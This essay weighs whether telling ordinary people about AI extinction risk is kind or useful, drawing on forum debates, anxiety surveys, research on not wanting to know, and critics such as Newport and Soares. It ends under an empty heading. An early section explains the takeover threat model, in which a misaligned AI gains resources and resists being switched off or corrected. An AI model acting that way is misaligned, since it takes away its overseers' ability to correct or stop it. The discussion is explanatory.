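# Is it kind to warn people about AI doom when they cannot act on it?

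## The question and the people it concerns

AI doom means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Some people who think this is a real possibility make a deliberate effort, called outreach, to tell others, whether one relative or millions of readers. Critics of outreach, some of them just as frightened, answer that it upsets people who can do nothing about the danger. People on both sides tend to confuse whether telling is kind to the listener, whether it is permissible, and whether it does any good.

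A short exchange from June 2022 contains most of the argument. A newcomer to LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, asked whether it was wrong to "doom speak to strangers". They asked in the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread*, which a member had started for people too intimidated to ask basic questions after reading "AGI Ruin", a bleak post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.) The newcomer wanted acquaintances to care about AI risk but didn't know how hard to push, or whether to bring it up every time they met. Saying they were fine would be a lie, so they wondered whether it would be best to say they were only "mildly concerned".

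One commenter questioned why it matters whether the people around you care about AI doom. The commenter argued that telling everybody makes sense for problems like AIDS and polluted groundwater, because people who know about them can help by using protection or no longer dumping motor oil in the backyard. The commenter grouped AI with nuclear war and experiments that make viruses more dangerous, problems that a few people work on more or less full time, and favored recruiting more of those people but saw nothing to gain from warning relatives such as a mother-in-law.

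The newcomer replied with five reasons for warning the public. Building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is a grab for power, and people should have a say in it or at least some idea of what is coming. Nobody knows what humanity would want such a system to do, and an artist can speak to that as well as a machine-learning researcher can. Politicians will care more when the public cares, as with nuclear war, and developers will be easier to dissuade if a large part of humanity is pressing them to stop. A democracy whose citizens care about safety may look more reliable to other countries. Finally, the newcomer found it dispiriting when nobody knew what the newcomer was talking about.

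Hardly any of this concerns the mother-in-law. Public pressure, trust between countries and better-chosen goals for AI are benefits to the world, and the loneliness is the newcomer's. Only the idea that people deserve a say is about what she is owed, and even if she is owed the news, it could make her miserable. The commenter on the other side gave her no more consideration, deciding that the warning was useless without asking whether she might want it anyway.

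### What AI doom is and how likely people think it is

The fear rests on a short argument. Engineers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting a network until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so what it will pursue in a new situation is partly a guess. If such systems outdo people at AI research, they can build better successors, which build better ones again, in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off. So a very capable system whose aims are even somewhat wrong could work against the people trying to correct it, and would probably win.

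One person in the 2022 thread asked why we should assume that an AGI would pursue a single goal so relentlessly when humans don't, and neither do governments or companies, which are cleverer than any one human. Others replied that a system able to modify itself would achieve more by becoming more single-minded, and that even if one laboratory built a mild system, another would eventually build an ambitious one. Someone suggested building in a guaranteed stop button, but conceded that working out how to do it is the hard part.

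With so many contestable steps, estimates naturally vary. People in AI ask one another for their p(doom), half-joking slang for a personal estimate of the probability of doom. In The Public’s Radio's *As AI advances doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the founder of a company whose AI swiped through a dating app for its users hoped superintelligence would bring a utopia without work, but then acknowledged that it might kill everybody. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, puts the chance of AI killing humanity in the next decade above 10%. The LessWrong essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* holds that hardly anyone who has studied the danger thinks it is really small. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, by contrast, claims that humanity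 could survive a superintelligence whose aims don't match humanity's. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the whole idea as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Some estimates cover only the next ten years while others have no time limit, and some count any loss of control while others count only extinction. The rest is real disagreement, which matters to the ethics of warning people because any warning is based on somebody's estimate. Someone who announces that everyone is going to die is claiming more than anyone knows, and the next well-informed person the listener meets might say "probably not".

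### Kind, permissible, good overall

Warning someone about AI doom is kind when it comes from concern for that particular person's good, which includes thinking about how the news will affect them. A man who blurts out his fears to his sister because he can't stand being alone with them may love her very much, but at that moment he is looking for comfort and hasn't asked what the news will do to her. If he instead thought about it for a month and concluded that she would want to know, telling her would be kind even if he had misjudged her and the result was bad.

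Whether a warning is kind is a separate question from whether it is permissible and whether it does good overall. Suppose a campaigner hands out leaflets about AI doom outside a railway station, and one of them ruins a commuter's week. He broke no promise and told no lie, so on most views he was allowed to do it. But he wasn't being kind to her, because he never thought about her. The leaflets do good overall if they help bring about a sensible law, and harm if all they do is convince commuters that people who worry about AI are cranks. Neither result changes whether he was allowed to hand them out or whether he was kind to her.

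The mother-in-law argument is therefore about whether warning her does good overall. It might support a conclusion about kindness, but only if she is also better off without news she can't use. That may be true of her, but it is a claim about one woman, and only someone who knows her could make it.

### Lying, silence, answering, volunteering

The newcomer's suggested answer, "mildly concerned," was meant to mislead, though it is easy to mistake for tact. Suppose a man believes there is a one-in-five chance of AI doom. He can bring this up with his mother-in-law unasked, or keep quiet. If she has seen something on the news and asks whether he believes it, he can answer truthfully, or he can lie and tell her it's all hype. "I'm mildly concerned" is a smaller lie of the same sort if he says it to give her a false idea of what he thinks.

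If the comparison with AIDS and groundwater works, it gives him a reason not to volunteer the warning, but not a reason to lie. Someone who says "don't tell people who can't act" is usually thinking of unasked warnings, and the case is much harder to make once she has asked. Even then, he can ask how much she wants to hear, or give a short, truthful answer and see whether she asks for more.

Another commenter in the thread suggested taking a real interest in whatever the other person knows most about, because sooner or later they will ask what interests the speaker. The speaker then gives a short pitch, rehearsed and adapted to the audience, and lets the listener steer. The commenter thought people who never ask are probably not worth persuading. This method falls awkwardly between volunteering a warning and answering a question, since the listener does ask but the speaker has been angling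 for it. Still, it leaves uninterested people alone, and the suggested pitch is gentle. The speaker explains that AI may one day drive its own development and that researchers are trying to make sure its values include human well-being, but doesn't mention anybody dying. Listeners who want the rest have to ask, which seems a decent way of letting people choose how much they hear, provided the speaker answers honestly.

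A mass campaign cannot adjust its warning to each person who receives it. Someone talking to one person can watch how they react, change the subject, or call the next day. A post or an advertisement reaches senators, insomniacs and children in the same words, and its writer will never learn who most of them were. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who came across extinction warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school. Campaigners can be considerate towards an audience in general by not exaggerating and by saying what people might do. But kindness in the strict sense is directed at a particular person, and a campaign is not, so its defenders have to argue that it is permissible and does good overall.

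### Who cannot act?

Acting on a warning about AI doom can mean lowering the risk or arranging one's own life with that risk in mind. The same warning might reach a retired bus driver who frightens easily and sleeps badly, a 40-year-old voter with no special knowledge, a 15-year-old, and a university student of machine learning.

The student can do both. There are research jobs to aim for and employers to avoid, and someone who has not yet chosen a career can easily change their plans. A machine-learning engineer in the 2022 thread was in nearly the same position. The engineer was in their late thirties and worked for a company that trained its own language models. They had read most of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and wanted to help, but had children to provide for, no family money, and no wish to start a new career. Other commenters still suggested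 organisations that give career advice and an introductory course on AI safety. Keeping quiet about the risk would probably not have done this person a favour.

It is harder to say whether a voter can act. One vote or letter changes almost nothing, but several million create public pressure, which may change a good deal, and that pressure can only come from persuading individual voters like her. So "she can't do anything about it" is close to true of her alone but possibly false of the group she belongs to. The commenter who brought up the mother-in-law was thinking of her alone, while the newcomer was thinking of the group.

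The retired driver has the same vote as the forty-year-old and probably more free time to write to a representative, so he is no more helpless to lower the risk. I suspect people offer someone like him as the clear case of a listener who cannot act mostly because he is fragile and the warning would hurt him more. That is a good reason for holding back, but it is different from being unable to act, and it would apply equally to a fragile machine-learning student.

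The 15-year-old cannot vote in most countries and has little money, and adults make many of the big decisions. But the 15-year-old also has more life left to plan than anyone else on the list. They can still choose what to study, what work to train for, where to live and whether to have children, and a frightened teenager could make serious mistakes in those choices.

How much it makes sense for people to rearrange their lives depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose the driver comes to believe there is a 10% chance of AI doom within ten years. That leaves a 90% chance that AI will not have ended the world by then, and he will still want his savings and his hip operation. Small changes make sense, like seeing the grandchildren this summer rather than next. At the same probability, the 15-year-old will very probably still need the exam results. Larger changes would make sense at 80%,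 and some people do hold estimates that high. Someone who passes on the dread without giving a probability, or without saying how many informed people dispute it, leaves out information the listener needs to make any use of the warning.

### What has changed since 2022

In 2022, the commenter could fairly assume that if nobody told the mother-in-law, she wouldn't hear, or would hear only from films. That became less true over time, though unevenly. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a period when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and famous researchers toured the world giving warnings. By its account, everyone then moved on and used AI to plan children's birthday parties. The lull can't have been complete, because in October 2025 the Fox News media critic Howard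 Kurtz was already asking in *Apocalypse Now?* (2025) why the press had suddenly become alarmed. He quoted a New York Times article in which Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited researcher alive, spoke of losing sleep over the future.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher there and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The accusation drew 142 million views on the social network X alone in about a day and a half, according to Axios. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who was staying in the job, publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity. Members of Congress from both parties also voiced alarm, including Ted Cruz, a Republican senator better known for wanting to beat China to advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given reporters similar warnings for years.

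Much of the outreach now comes from the companies building the technology, which complicates its motives. Axios noted that critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up the technology. Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings work as marketing because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. A warning can be true and also help sell a product, but a listener who suspects a sales pitch has a reason to discount it and may find a relative with nothing to sell easier to believe.

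Even before that September, many people agreed with the warning. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would get beyond human control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Ticking "somewhat likely" takes little effort, and the figures don't measure how many of those people lie awake worrying. Many have presumably heard the claim, half believed it and carried on as before.

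The son-in-law can no longer keep the news from his mother-in-law by staying silent. If he says nothing, she may just get it from a headline, with nobody to ask. If he speaks, he probably isn't telling her anything she hasn't heard, but she learns that someone she knows believes it. That could frighten her far more than the headline did, or it could be her first chance to talk about it.

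## The case for not telling people who cannot act

The mother-in-law may have heard about AI doom already, but her son-in-law still has to decide whether to bring it up. The argument that he shouldn't goes roughly like this:

1. Hearing it from him will cause her real distress.
2. She can do nothing useful with the warning.
3. It is unkind to distress someone for no benefit.
4. So he should not raise the subject unasked.

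People who oppose telling those who cannot act start from two different beliefs about AI. The commenter who brought up the mother-in-law in 2022 thought the risk was real but that telling her about it was pointless. Others think the risk is exaggerated, so she would be suffering over something that isn't going to happen. People in the second group usually do more than stay silent, since they also have a reason to reassure her and to tell whoever is frightening her to stop.

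### How much distress, and from what

One content writer first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. Her employer promised to stick with human writers for the time being, but this didn't comfort her, and she began reading about AI. An interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made her fear for her life, and a podcast with Yudkowsky was bleaker still. She spent a month looking for an article saying that most experts expected something milder, and never found one. Soon she was spending every free moment collecting strangers' estimates of when AGI would arrive and whether it would kill everyone, which she compared to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. Her friends and family thought her worry was ridiculous. She couldn't see how someone with school-level maths could help, and she found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked.

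Her case is close to what the argument needs, because she was miserable and had no obvious way to help. But she went looking for the information herself, and the people close to her could only tell her that it was silly. A friend who knew the subject might have made that month easier. She also described herself as prone to this kind of anxiety, so the same articles might not have troubled another reader.

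A milder case appears among the reader comments on Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post discussed below. The commenter, who was just entering adulthood, hoped to make art, travel and eventually spend retirement building model trains, without anyone drastically changing the world first. The comment ends with roughly the words "Guess I'm just along for the ride."

Such accounts prove that the distress happens, but attempts to measure how often have gone badly. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reported that 96% of participants in Saudi Arabia were anxious about death in connection with AI, and 92.7% about meaninglessness. The researchers recruited 300 people through social media in the second half of 2023, taking whoever was easy to reach and excluding anyone with a diagnosed mental illness. Participants answered 13 yes-or-no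 items from an existing questionnaire, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". The researchers changed the items only by adding a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each one.

Nobody answered the items without that phrase, so we can't tell how much of the anxiety was related to AI. Nearly half the participants (47.7%) said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, and it is hard to see how they could have been dreading it. 82% answered no to "I know life has meaning", which raises doubts about how carefully people were reading. Even a much better survey couldn't establish that warnings had caused people's fear if it questioned them only once.

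Psychiatrists have been more cautious. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, reviewed the literature and sorted the distress into five kinds: fear of failing to keep up, of losing one's job or role, of intrusive and unexplainable systems, of machines that seem human, and of catastrophe. Only the last is fear of AI doom. Jo thinks warnings from prominent experts, media stories and people's own imaginations may strengthen it. But AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis, and Jo finds only limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms. In one survey of 217 Romanian adults that Jo cites, stress over AI technology, which a person can have without ever thinking about extinction, accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety.

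Therapists report hearing about AI a lot. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly hears about it at work, even from clients outside the technology industry. Thompson has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, but "existential" need not mean extinction. Futurism's *AI Anxiety* recounts an interview with Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland who keeps hearing the question "Where do I fit now?" People who ask it fear being useless rather than dying. The Silicon Valley psychotherapist in Mousicos (2026), *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI*, was also talking about AI's arrival in the workplace. Therapists meet only people who have come for help, so they can't say how common the fear is among everyone else.

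The headline "1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI", from KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), also mixes different fears. Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, supplied the article, but its own *Pulse on Mental Health Report* puts the figure at 21%, well below personal finances (48%) and political news (38%). Those people named "increasing use of AI" as a source of anxiety, which Thriveworks suggests might reflect worries about jobs, privacy, climate change or existential dread. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) also reports growing concern about emerging technology, but current events and bills were the most common sources of anxiety, at 62% each.

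Some people suffer badly, but nobody knows how many of them suffer because someone warned them about AI doom. The son-in-law can decide whether to warn his mother-in-law without a national figure, because he has probably known for years whether she is the sort of person who lies awake after the evening news.

### Whether she could use it

Campaigners can reply that a person who is warned adds to public pressure, but she would share any benefit with eight billion others and bear her sleepless nights alone.

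A better reply is that she might live differently. One person's estimate of the time left before AGI shrank by about 20 years over a few months. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis and sought counseling, and antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement, but they spend more freely and throw more parties with loved ones. They were also changing careers to work on AI. Most people can't do that, but they can make more time for loved ones. The content writer, however, found planning harder once she was frightened. The same news can help one person set priorities and leave another unable to open a savings account, and it isn't obvious beforehand which will happen.

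Defenders of silence can also point to the advice that frightened people get. Thriveworks' counselors suggest drawing a circle and writing what you can control inside it, such as going back to paper cookbooks or turning off news notifications, and everything else outside. The computer scientist Boaz Barak likewise advises against dwelling on what one cannot control. If the best thing someone can do with a warning is put it out of her mind, it seems odd to warn her. That is a good objection to telling someone who has never heard of AI doom, but it is weaker if a headline has already half-frightened her, because a calm conversation may let her stop thinking about it.

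### What she would want

A warning about AI doom could still be worth something to a person who can't act on it. She may want to know why her son-in-law has been so gloomy, or she may hate having things kept from her. So whether the distress comes "for no benefit" depends partly on her preferences. The best evidence that many people would rather not know comes from research unrelated to AI.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), studied deliberate ignorance, the choice not to learn something that matters to you even when finding out takes no effort. Interviewers questioned 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain face to face, in samples that matched each country's population on traits such as age and gender. In Germany, 89.5% didn't want to know today when their partner would die, 87.7% didn't want to know when they themselves would die, and 87.3% didn't want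 to know the cause of their own death. Asked to imagine being newly married, 86.5% didn't want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. The Spanish results were similar. Only about 1% of people wanted the answer to all ten questions, half of which were about pleasanter things, such as Christmas presents.

Their explanation is anticipated regret. A person imagines each possible answer and how much better or worse off they would be for knowing it, counting ignorance as zero. The answer with the biggest effect, good or bad, settles the choice. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old rates learning of an early death at −50, an average lifespan at 0 and a long life at +20. The −50 outweighs the +20, so the 50-year-old prefers not to know. The probabilities of the three answers play no part, so the theory can be applied to AI doom even though people disagree about how likely it is. The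 bad answer is also extreme in that case, which favours not knowing. The theory also predicts that people become less willing to know as the event gets closer. If so, the people who expect AI doom soonest will have the least willing listeners.

But the questions differ from the son-in-law's case. The interviewers offered a definite fact about a private misfortune, whereas he has a disputed probability of a public one that governments might still prevent. The offer was also hypothetical. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero note that typically only 10% to 30% of people refuse a real medical test. Refusal can be more common when the truth is painful and people can do little about it. According to *Uncertainty about paternity*, about 40% of adult citizens believed that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had kept a file on them, and more than half of those never read it after the archives opened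 in 1991. Some feared finding out which friends or relatives had informed on them. Responses to AI doom could follow either pattern. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose events that seemed likely to produce deliberate ignorance, and they warn against extending the results to other events.

A more awkward difference is that the Germans and Spaniards were asked whether they wanted to know and chose not to. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explicitly exclude cases where somebody else withholds the information, such as a doctor who doesn't disclose a cancer diagnosis. A son-in-law who keeps quiet is in that doctor's position. He can't easily let her choose either, because asking "Would you want to know if AI might kill us all?" gives away most of the answer.

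People may also be poor judges of how they will feel afterwards. *Knowledge, attitudes and decision regret* surveyed 296 people to whom the 100,000 Genomes Project had offered genome sequencing. Between 12 and 18 months later, their average regret about the decision was around 12 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it was no higher among those who had received a result than among those who hadn't. That is mildly encouraging for people who tell, but these participants had decided for themselves whether to go ahead, while the mother-in-law would be told over lunch without being asked first.

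### A right not to know

Some bioethicists go further and hold that people can be entitled to stay ignorant. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient may not want to know that she carries a gene for a disease. International agreements on medical ethics recognize this right, which Davies (2020) describes as one that patients hold against medical professionals. Davies adds that philosophers mostly accept a right to know and argue about its limits, but dispute whether a right not to know exists. Critics say that nobody can choose well in ignorance, and that recognizing the right would bring back the old practice of doctors deciding what patients should hear. Roberto Andorno answers in *The right not to know* (2004) that refusing information can itself be a way of running one's own life. Dive (2021) argues in *From a Right to a Preference* that doctors should treat not wanting to know as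 a preference, to be weighed against other considerations, rather than as a right.

In *Is There a Right Not to Know*, Berkman says the difficulty is a conflict between respecting a patient's choice not to know and giving her information that could help her. If the mother-in-law can't use the warning, most of that conflict disappears, and her claim to be left alone looks stronger than the patient's.

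Andorno's version of the right still fits the mother-in-law badly, because nobody may presume that a person wants to stay ignorant; she has to say so. She hasn't, and if her son-in-law decides for her, he is behaving like the old-fashioned doctor. Andorno also lets the right give way when silence would expose other people to serious harm, and campaigners think widespread silence about AI does expose people to such harm. Other defenders of the right appeal to psychological privacy, which an unwelcome disclosure can invade even if the person never had a chance to refuse it. That argument would protect her, but it would also rule out much ordinary news.

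The right not to know is most convincing once she has heard the warning and asked him to drop it. He should then drop it, and he can see why without a theory of rights. Before that, he can only guess what she would want. If he thinks she would hate hearing the warning and gain nothing from it, he has a good reason not to volunteer it.

### Newport on "doom trolling"

These arguments apply even if the risk is large. People who think it is small see the distress as needless as well as useless, and have more reason to blame those who spread it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made this criticism of the AI companies in June 2026, after Anthropic published a report on AI that might soon design its own successors. Anthropic warned that humans could lose control of such systems, but suggested that it had to keep developing AI as long as less cautious developers did. In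 the New York Times essay *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Newport compared this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might start bursting into flames and that nothing could be done.

Newport calls the habit "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they must stop building them immediately and lobby to make everyone else stop. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to raise their share price, recruit engineers or win regulations that hamper competitors. He considers it monstrous to keep building in the first case and to spread such fear in the second. He rejects the defense that China would build the technology anyway, arguing that somebody else's possible wrongdoing doesn't justify your own.

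If the companies do believe what they say, though, Newport's complaint is that they keep building AI. A company that expected a catastrophe and carried on would be no better for keeping quiet, and the warning might be the most decent thing it did. Newport's dilemma also doesn't apply to a son-in-law who warns his family over lunch and has nothing to sell. The essay supports keeping quiet there only if the fear is also unfounded. Newport does think it is, and tells readers of his blog that companies can build very useful AI products without moving toward existential harm. That may well be possible, but it doesn't show that the companies are doing it.

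Newport also says on the blog that the warnings damage the mental health of tens of millions of people, and in the Times that this damage has arguably outweighed all the good AI has done so far. He cites no survey for either claim. In an interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he mentions messages from people whom the companies' warnings have made miserable. Thriveworks' 21% would come to more than 50 million American adults, but that includes everyone who finds the spread of AI stressful, for whatever reason. Newport says the companies also spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, so the people they frightened may have been worried about their salaries rather than AI doom.

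One reader of the blog objected that Newport's first alternative could have described the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business put humanity at grave risk and worked hard and successfully to conceal it. Another reader found the comparison far-fetched because the AI companies are advertising the danger. Newport's remedy is worrying because it could remove that difference. He wants companies to take full responsibility for harm and governments to make safety assessments compulsory, so he isn't asking for a cover-up. But he also wants companies to talk like ordinary consumer businesses and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. He even praises a bland, cheerful OpenAI paper because nothing in it stirred his emotions, though a company hiding a serious danger could have published the same paper.

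## The case for telling them

One argument for telling the mother-in-law about AI doom is that she has a right to know. A company that hid a serious danger from the people it affects would wrong them even if they could do nothing about it. People also argue that she could use the warning in her own life, and that she and millions of others could together make governments act.

### The right to know

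In 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that humanity was not going to survive AI and should try to die with slightly more dignity. In the argument that followed, one commenter wrote that people deserve to know the probable future. Another, who had made the case in a magazine, replied that nobody had hidden it. The arguments were on the public internet, Yudkowsky had explained them on Sam Harris's podcast, and Bostrom had written a book, gone on Joe Rogan's show and talked to the British government. This commenter was impatient with critics who ignored these efforts and asked for more.

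The two of them may have had different duties in mind. A right to know might require informed people only to publish what they know and answer questions honestly, in which case the book and the podcasts were enough. Or it might require someone to go and tell her.

Suppose a factory owner stores explosives beside a village and puts the safety report in a library in the capital. Most of us would say he still has a duty to warn the villagers in person, even though the report is public, because he put them in danger without asking and they don't know there is anything to look up. Now suppose one villager's son-in-law reads the report. He shouldn't lie to her if she asks about it. But he didn't store the explosives, and if he has a duty to tell her without being asked, it comes mostly from the fact that she could move house.

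She can't move away from AI doom. The companies are in the factory owner's position, so they owe the public a warning that people will hear. This is a good answer to Newport, who wishes they sounded more like ordinary businesses. The son-in-law owes her a truthful answer, but it is hard to argue that her right to know obliges him to raise the subject over lunch. He would have more of a duty if the companies were silent, since she might then never find out, but in 2026 they do talk about the risk.

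Publishing does leave a lot of people out, and someone can suffer from the news and still resent the people who kept it within their own circle. One outsider complained about this on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The outsider wrote that ordinary people seemed to be welcome only if they spent hours educating themselves, and that the experts were afraid the public would overreact to the possible end of the world. The outsider blamed those experts for a constant background anxiety, yet still wanted advertisements, leaflets and marches so that everyone else would hear.

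### Using the warning in her own life

*To know or not to know* (arisAlexis, 2025) makes an unusually direct case for telling people who cannot act. It grants, for the sake of argument, that ordinary people have no influence over AI, and lists what they would still gain from knowing that superintelligence is near. They could take the big trip now, confess to their crush, and stop working overtime for a promotion five years away. They could give up smoking, because medicine may soon extend life so much that an early death would mean losing thousands of years instead of ten. They could buy shares or land, which should do well once machines do the work. They could prepare for loss as the Stoics did, by imagining each morning that they were seeing their families for the last time. And when things start to go wrong, they might be less likely to freeze like the people of Pompeii who stood watching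 Vesuvius.

Most of this is useful to someone who learns that AI will change everything. It is less useful to someone who learns that AI may kill everyone, because shares and healthy lungs are only worth having if there is a future to enjoy them in. arisAlexis had set up meetings in three cities to spread the news, but a commenter pointed out that the post never mentioned extinction. arisAlexis conceded that knowing you might die, with no way to change course, adds no value, except perhaps by provoking a worldwide revolt against the AI companies.

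It may even concede too much, because the trip and the confession do make more sense if time is short. Savings are less affected. A 10% chance of AI doom within ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, which should matter to a saver roughly as much as losing one percentage point of interest. A 70-year-old man is already more likely than that to die in any given year. A son-in-law who believes the 10% figure therefore has very little to tell her that bears on her finances. An 80% chance over the same ten years is about 15% a year, and at that rate it is hard to see the point of a pension.

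He can also give her most of the benefit without warning her. If it would be good for her to see more of her grandchildren, he can invite her for August without worrying her. She would need to hear about AI doom only to make decisions she would otherwise think foolish, like retiring early or spending her savings, and she would regret those most if the world carried on.

### Public pressure and blunt speech

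The third argument holds even if she gains nothing from the warning. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, argues that AI companies won't slow down by themselves because the market and international competition both reward speed. In Wilson's view, safety research needs more time than this race allows, and only governments can provide it. They will act only when a great many people insist, as happened with nuclear weapons.

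Nate Soares thinks that people who want such pressure have been too timid. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls urging the guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

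Soares also offers the advance praise for the book as evidence. Of about seven national security professionals approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that cold emails to celebrities mostly got no answer, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

The evidence on legislation is harder to interpret. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too mild. In his view, nobody who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians suspected a scheme to protect big companies from competition. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

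Commenters who broadly sympathised still had reservations. One agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their fears, but pointed out that someone's fear might be only that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, because the listener may feel stupid and hide their doubts. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious, and that being blunt doesn't mean being rude.

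Soares recommends saying things like "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." That might be just what a senator needs to hear, but the mother-in-law would take it very differently. Almost all of the evidence for bluntness comes from generals, officials and other people with some power to act, so it does little to show that she should be told too, unless telling people like her really does create pressure.

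### Does telling people change their minds?

In March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments and common questions to him for about 35 minutes, and Soares also took audience questions. Kestin and Soares asked people at the start and end of the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

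The change was smaller than that sounds, because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys picked the same range twice. The roughly 180 attendees had all chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and only one of the 89 had never heard the arguments before. The effect was clearest among the 15 who had heard a little about them, nine of whom raised their estimates while none lowered them.

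It is unclear whether those newcomers left better informed. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question, though theirs did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The Harvard audience arrived with a far higher estimate, which then rose further. None of its ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but that is too few people to mean much. Researchers' views may also have changed since 2023, but if their answer then was about right, the evening misled people.

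Kestin and Soares, one of whom had given the talk, asked the audience about confidence, which went up. They did not ask about distress or what people intended to do, and they never contacted the audience again.

Wilson ran a smaller test on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited online for about $126. Each person read one of four short pieces on AI risk, for about three minutes on average, and then reported how it had changed their views. 79% said they were more concerned, 21% said much more, and about 80% had become more supportive of regulation. A story about humans gradually losing control had the biggest effect, but the differences between the pieces could easily be due to chance.

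Everyone who answered the questions had first read about the danger, so there is no comparison group. People also tend to say that a text has moved them when the question practically invites it, and friends and relatives are even more likely to do so. Wilson thanks them for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, whether they were really interested or "just too polite to tell me to stop". The mother-in-law may have felt the same pressure to be polite.

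Wilson counts greater concern as success, but someone trying to protect the respondent might count it as harm. Neither study shows whether the extra concern led people to write to Congress or to lose sleep.

### Is extinction the right thing to tell them?

Even if people accept the warning, they may not act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which was most likely, and which least likely, to make them do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about extinction came last.

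Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death put people on the defensive, that most people underestimate how fast an accelerating process can run, and that nothing in ordinary life resembles a takeover by machines. The result has limits, because people ranked messages against one another, and the theme that came last could still move some of them. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a representative. The youngest adults ranked extinction fourth of the six themes. The researchers ran the test in October 2025, almost a year before the warnings that reached 142 million views.

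If they are right, the public-pressure argument may not require anyone to tell the mother-in-law about AI doom. Campaigners could talk to her about her grandson's job prospects and ask for much the same regulations. Soares would call that cowardly if the campaigners were really afraid of extinction, and people may notice when a campaigner's stated reason isn't the main one. It might not be gentler either, since messages about children did well partly because parents can easily imagine a chatbot leading their own child to suicide.

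Warning people too soon also carries a risk. In 2023, after many prominent scientists and AI executives had signed public warnings, one worried observer wrote that the campaign might have been too successful too early. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, people in 2028 would remember the panic, see mostly useful products and feel foolish, just as the real danger was approaching. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be even harder to persuade a second time. The observer advised people to keep saying that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive.

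Several readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the alarm silly. Another answered that impressive products that seemed harmless would make people relax. The first group's prediction has held up better so far, because AI has advanced extremely fast and the public is not bored with it. But the warning was about 2028 and later, and campaigners who name an early year for the end of the world still run that risk.

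### From opinion to policy

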